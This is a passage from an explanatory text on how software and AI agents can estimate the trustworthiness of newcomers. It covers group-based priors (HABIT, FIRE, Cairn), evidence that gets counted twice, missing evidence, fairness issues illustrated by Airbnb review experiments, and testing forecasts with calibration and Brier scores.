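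Teacy and colleagues suggest putting newcomers in a separate group to deal with whitewashing, where agents with bad records return under new names. The more whitewashers there are, the worse the group performs and the less trusters will rely on any new name. Honest newcomers therefore lose trust only in proportion to the amount of whitewashing. This is a sensible way to forecast how newcomers will behave, but it deters whitewashing less than giving every newcomer the lowest rating would. For example, an agent whose record has reduced its trust to 0.3 still gains by returning as a stranger at 0.66.

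### How well HABIT predicts newcomers

Only some of HABIT's experiments concern newcomers. In these simulations, a truster had to assess a trustee it had never dealt with and had no reports about. It had observed either 7 or 20 other members of the trustee's group, depending on the run. Teacy and colleagues varied how similar the members were and how often the truster had observed each one.

As the evidence that group members behaved alike increased, all three versions of HABIT made significantly smaller errors than a truster that treated every kind of behaviour as equally likely. Without such evidence, they did no worse. BLADE, the rival model in these tests, doesn't use group behaviour, so it did no better than that truster.

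A second set of experiments used 50 real web servers that host news sites. The researchers requested a page from each server once a minute for three to four days and recorded how long it took to respond. HABIT then predicted the response time of a server that the truster had never used. Observations of the other servers again reduced the error, although one version needed at least five of them before it improved on its starting guess. Web servers differ mainly in ability rather than intent, so this result supports using a group to predict an agent's ability more than its honesty.

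In HABIT's other experiments, the truster also received reports about the trustee itself. Many simulations supplied 54 reported observations of the trustee, which no newcomer could have. In the web experiment, reports from a computer on the truster's own network brought the error of one version of HABIT close to zero, well below its error when using group behaviour alone. The paper's main result, that HABIT is up to twice as accurate as BLADE, summarises simulations with and without these reports, so it doesn't measure how much HABIT helps with newcomers.

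Teacy and colleagues didn't compare HABIT with Burnett's stereotypes or with a truster that simply used the group's average. Their experiments show that information about a group is better than none, but not that a truster needs a two-level model to use it.

All these methods need data on comparable agents, which a new kind of service won't have. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) addresses the same problem for an assistant that must guess what a new user wants. The assistant uses a language model to reason about how the user would weigh one attribute against another, then turns the output into a prior that it can update. Compared with an uninformed prior, this improved the accuracy of early guesses by 5 to 40 percentage points across all seven datasets. A truster could use a language model in the same way to form a prior about a newcomer, but the method was tested on people's preferences and would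 need a separate test on suppliers' honesty.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If no group matches the newcomer closely, the truster can start from a broader group and adjust for what else it knows. The adjustment is easiest with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

Suppose 60 of the last 100 newcomers delivered on time, so the odds of on-time delivery are 60/40 = 1.5. The truster learns that this newcomer belongs to a trade association with a norm of prompt delivery. Of the 60 newcomers that delivered on time, 45 (75%) were members, compared with 10 (25%) of the 40 that didn't. Membership is therefore three times as common among those that delivered on time. By Bayes' rule, the truster triples the odds to 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

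The truster then reads that the association expels members who deliver late. This should leave the probability at 0.82, because all 55 members faced expulsion and 45 of them delivered. The threat of expulsion is evidence about incentives rather than norms, but only members face it, so it is three times as common among newcomers that delivered for the same reason that membership is. If the truster triples the odds again, they rise to 13.5 and the probability to 0.93, which is too high. The threat may be the reason that members deliver, but the truster already counted its effect when counting membership.

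A truster should risk losing no more than its potential gain multiplied by the odds. If it counts the association's rule twice, it will risk three times as much as it should.

To avoid this, the truster should compare only newcomers that share the evidence it has already used. If the association expelled late members in some cities but not in others, the truster could check whether members in the strict cities delivered more often. Likewise, if the starting group consists entirely of members, the truster has already counted membership and should not adjust for it again.

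Reports can also overlap when witnesses base their opinions on the same event. Huynh argues that FIRE avoids this problem by using only first-hand ratings. But a FIRE client that gives a trustee a signed rating also keeps a copy, so a truster that asks both can receive the same rating twice. HABIT could also give too much weight to reporters that copy each other, because it treats each reporter's reliability as independent of the others'.

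### When a source is missing

If the truster can't find out whether the newcomer belongs to the association, it should leave membership out and go back to the estimate of 60 out of 100. This is also the weighted average for members and non-members. Members make up 55% of newcomers and deliver 82% of the time, while the other 45% deliver 33% of the time, and 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.60. Treating an unknown newcomer as a non-member would make the estimate far too low, at 33 out of 100.

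Leaving a source out should also make the truster less certain. Members and non-members differ a lot, so success rates vary more in a group that mixes them than among members alone. By the formula for n, the truster should give the mixed group's average less weight, and the newcomer's first few jobs will change the estimate more.

FIRE similarly combines up to four trust values, from direct experience, rules about roles, witnesses' reports and the trustee's references. Each value has a reliability from 0 to 1, and the owner sets a coefficient for each source's importance. The overall value is an average in which each source's weight is its coefficient multiplied by its reliability.

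Suppose the coefficients are 2 for direct experience, 2 for role rules, 1 for witnesses and 1 for references. The truster has never met the trustee and can't find a witness. The truster's role rules give a trust value of 0.2 with reliability 0.5, and the references give 0.8 with reliability 0.6. The weights are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so trust is (1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8)/1.6 = 0.43 on FIRE's scale from −1 to 1. The missing sources have no weight in this average, but they lower its reliability, which is 1.6 divided by the sum of the coefficients, or 0.27. Entering both missing sources as fully reliable zeros would instead have lowered trust to 0.15.

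Unlike Bayes' rule, FIRE's average stays at 0.8 when two sources agree on 0.8, whether they are independent or one copied the other. This limits the damage from double counting, but it also means that independent favourable evidence can never raise trust above the highest rating from a single source.

The second difference is that role rules still carry substantial weight when the record is long. The reliability of direct experience can't exceed 1, so with these coefficients the weight of direct experience can't exceed 2. Role rules with a weight of 1 would still account for a third of the average after a thousand jobs, whereas a prior worth ten observations would account for about 1%. Huynh's later extension of FIRE reduces this problem by adjusting the coefficients to changes in the agent's environment.

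A single score can also hide that a source of evidence is missing. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. An unrated agent and one with fifty recent successes and fifty recent failures both have a score of 0.5, but the first has a confidence of 0 and the second has a confidence of 0.97. A truster might try the first on a small job and avoid the second.

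### When silence is evidence

The truster can sometimes learn from missing information. Suppose it asks newcomers for proof of membership, and 80% of members provide it. The silent newcomers are then 11 members and 45 non-members. If silent members are as reliable as other members, about 24 of these 56 newcomers will deliver, so silence lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.43. If only 10% of members provide proof, silence lowers it only to 0.59.

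Missing evidence counts against an agent when a trustworthy agent could easily have provided it and had a reason to. Agents tend to show only their best references, so one that has completed two hundred jobs and offers a single lukewarm reference probably has nothing better, while an agent on its second job may have only one reference to show.

A missing rating is much less informative if the trustee has no control over it. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation system for marketplaces where AI agents buy services. In this system, a new provider stays unrated for a buyer until another buyer with a connected payment history has used it, so the rating can be missing even if the provider is excellent.

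A lack of complaints can also be misleading. Chard and colleagues tested whether searching Cairn by task would find the tool or data source that an agent had used. The tool or source appeared in the first five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% when most of its ratings were bad. Descriptions of failures resembled the task less closely than descriptions of successes did, so the search tended to miss the tools that agents most needed a warning about.

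### Judging individuals by their group

A group's average can be accurate and still be unfair to many of its members. If a truster requires a 75% chance of success and a newcomer's group succeeds 70% of the time, the truster will refuse every member, including those who would never have failed. Those reliable members then can't build the record that would distinguish them from the rest of the group.

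The truster's suspicion can also change how others behave. Şensoy (2014) added stereotypes to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that one player's bias can give the others an incentive to defect. A player that expects distrust whatever it does has little to gain by cooperating. If it defects, its partner may take that as proof that the stereotype was right.

These problems are most serious when people are born into the group. *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2020) reports four field experiments with 1,801 hosts on the home-rental site Airbnb. The researchers sent hosts requests to stay from guest accounts that differed only in their reviews and in whether the guest's name sounded white or African American.

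Cui, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination in the Sharing Economy with Reviews*, give the acceptance rates from the first experiment:

| Guest's profile | White-sounding name | African American-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 47.9% | 28.8% |
| One positive review | 56.2% | 58.1% |

Without reviews, hosts accepted guests with white-sounding names 19 percentage points more often than guests with African American-sounding names. One positive review from another host closed this gap and doubled the second group's acceptance rate. In the second experiment, a review that wasn't positive reduced a 21.4-point gap to one statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a blank review reduced discrimination significantly. But when guests described themselves as neat and friendly, hosts still favoured white-sounding names by 12.8 points, a gap statistically similar to the one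 without that description.

In the University of Michigan's *More information, not less, would help eliminate bias in sharing economy*, Li explains that hosts who lack information about a guest infer the guest's quality from the average they expect of the guest's racial group. The effect of positive reviews fits this explanation, but the effect of blank reviews is harder to interpret. Hosts may have inferred that the earlier stay went well, or they may have learned from the review that other hosts accept such guests, a possibility Cui and colleagues also consider. The experiments measured only whether hosts accepted requests, so they provide no evidence that the hosts' beliefs about either group were accurate.

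It is encouraging for a truster that one review was enough to replace a judgement based on race, but the first review is hard to get. At these acceptance rates, a guest with an African American-sounding name would need to send about 3.5 requests on average to get a first stay, compared with 2.1 for a guest with a white-sounding name. A small first job on safe terms helps such a newcomer more than a more precise group average would.

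A truster should also avoid grouping by some features, such as race, even if they would improve its forecasts. People can't change their race, and in many kinds of business it is illegal to refuse them because of it. Leaving race out may not be enough if the program can use a name or an address to stand in for it, so the truster also has to check how its forecasts treat each racial group. Grouping software agents by operator or type of service is less objectionable, although an honest firm's agent can still lose work because similar firms cheated.

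### Testing the forecasts

A truster can test its probabilities by writing each one down before the job starts and comparing it with the result. The probabilities are calibrated if jobs succeed about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the jobs given a probability of about 0.7 succeed.

Checking calibration would show that the association's rule had been counted twice. A truster that gave all 55 members a probability of 0.93 would expect 51 of them to deliver, but only 45 did. The test needs a fair number of cases, though. If the truster gives twenty jobs a probability of 0.7, it should expect 14 successes, but anything from 10 to 18 could easily happen by chance.

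In simulations, Cairn's scores for unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. Those agents had built up ratings, so the result doesn't show that anyone can predict a newcomer's success on its first job as accurately.

If 60% of newcomers succeed, a truster that gives every newcomer a probability of 0.60 is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help it choose between them. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish good cases from bad ones. To calculate it, the truster takes the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), squares it, and averages the results. A perfect score is 0, and a truster that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

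Squaring the differences ensures that an honest forecast gets the best score on average. If a trustee succeeds 70% of the time, a truster that forecasts 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for forecasting 1 (lower is better). Without squaring, forecasting 1 would score better, at 0.30 against 0.42. Teacy and colleagues could safely use the average unsquared error in HABIT's simulations because they knew each trustee's true behaviour and didn't have to score the forecasts against single outcomes.

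The truster can use the same score to find out which sources help. It repeats each forecast without one source, treating that source as missing rather than as zero, and compares the scores. The table shows this for five invented jobs.

| Job | Outcome | All sources | Without relationships | Without norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Success | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
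| 4 | Success | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Failure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.158** | **0.170** | **0.102** |

With all sources, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.09, giving an average score of 0.158. The score gets slightly worse without the evidence from relationships, so that evidence seems to have helped. It improves without the evidence from norms, so the truster may have relied on a rule that trustees don't follow. But that improvement comes entirely from job 3, and five jobs are far too few to confirm either effect. If results stayed this variable, the truster would need about 900 jobs to be reasonably sure that a benefit as small as the one from relationships was real.

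Removing one source at a time can also make useful evidence look worthless. If the truster drops either the association's norm or the threat of expulsion but keeps the other, its forecasts won't change, because exactly the same newcomers are subject to both. The truster has to remove both to see that membership matters. In the example of the 100 newcomers, removing both raises the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.24.

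In Huynh's simulated market, customers that relied only on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than customers that used providers' references did after 5. The test measured how much customers gained rather than how accurate their forecasts were. A truster may care more about gains, but gains also depend on which providers are available.

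All these tests can miss wrongful refusals, because a truster sees results only from the agents it hires. If it wrongly refuses everyone from a certain group, it will never see a result that reveals the mistake. Chard and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated agents that always gave wrong answers. Cairn identified these agents almost perfectly when other agents chose partners at random, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 1 means no missed liars and no false accusations. It scored 0.94 when agents chose partners in proportion to their ratings. When agents refused any partner below a fixed rating and level of confidence, the score fell to 0.07, because the suspects got no more work and so no more ratings.

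A truster can test its forecasts for candidates it would normally refuse by occasionally giving one of them, chosen at random, a small job and recording its forecast as usual. If it gave these candidates an average success probability of 40% and 70% of them succeed, it has been turning away good partners.
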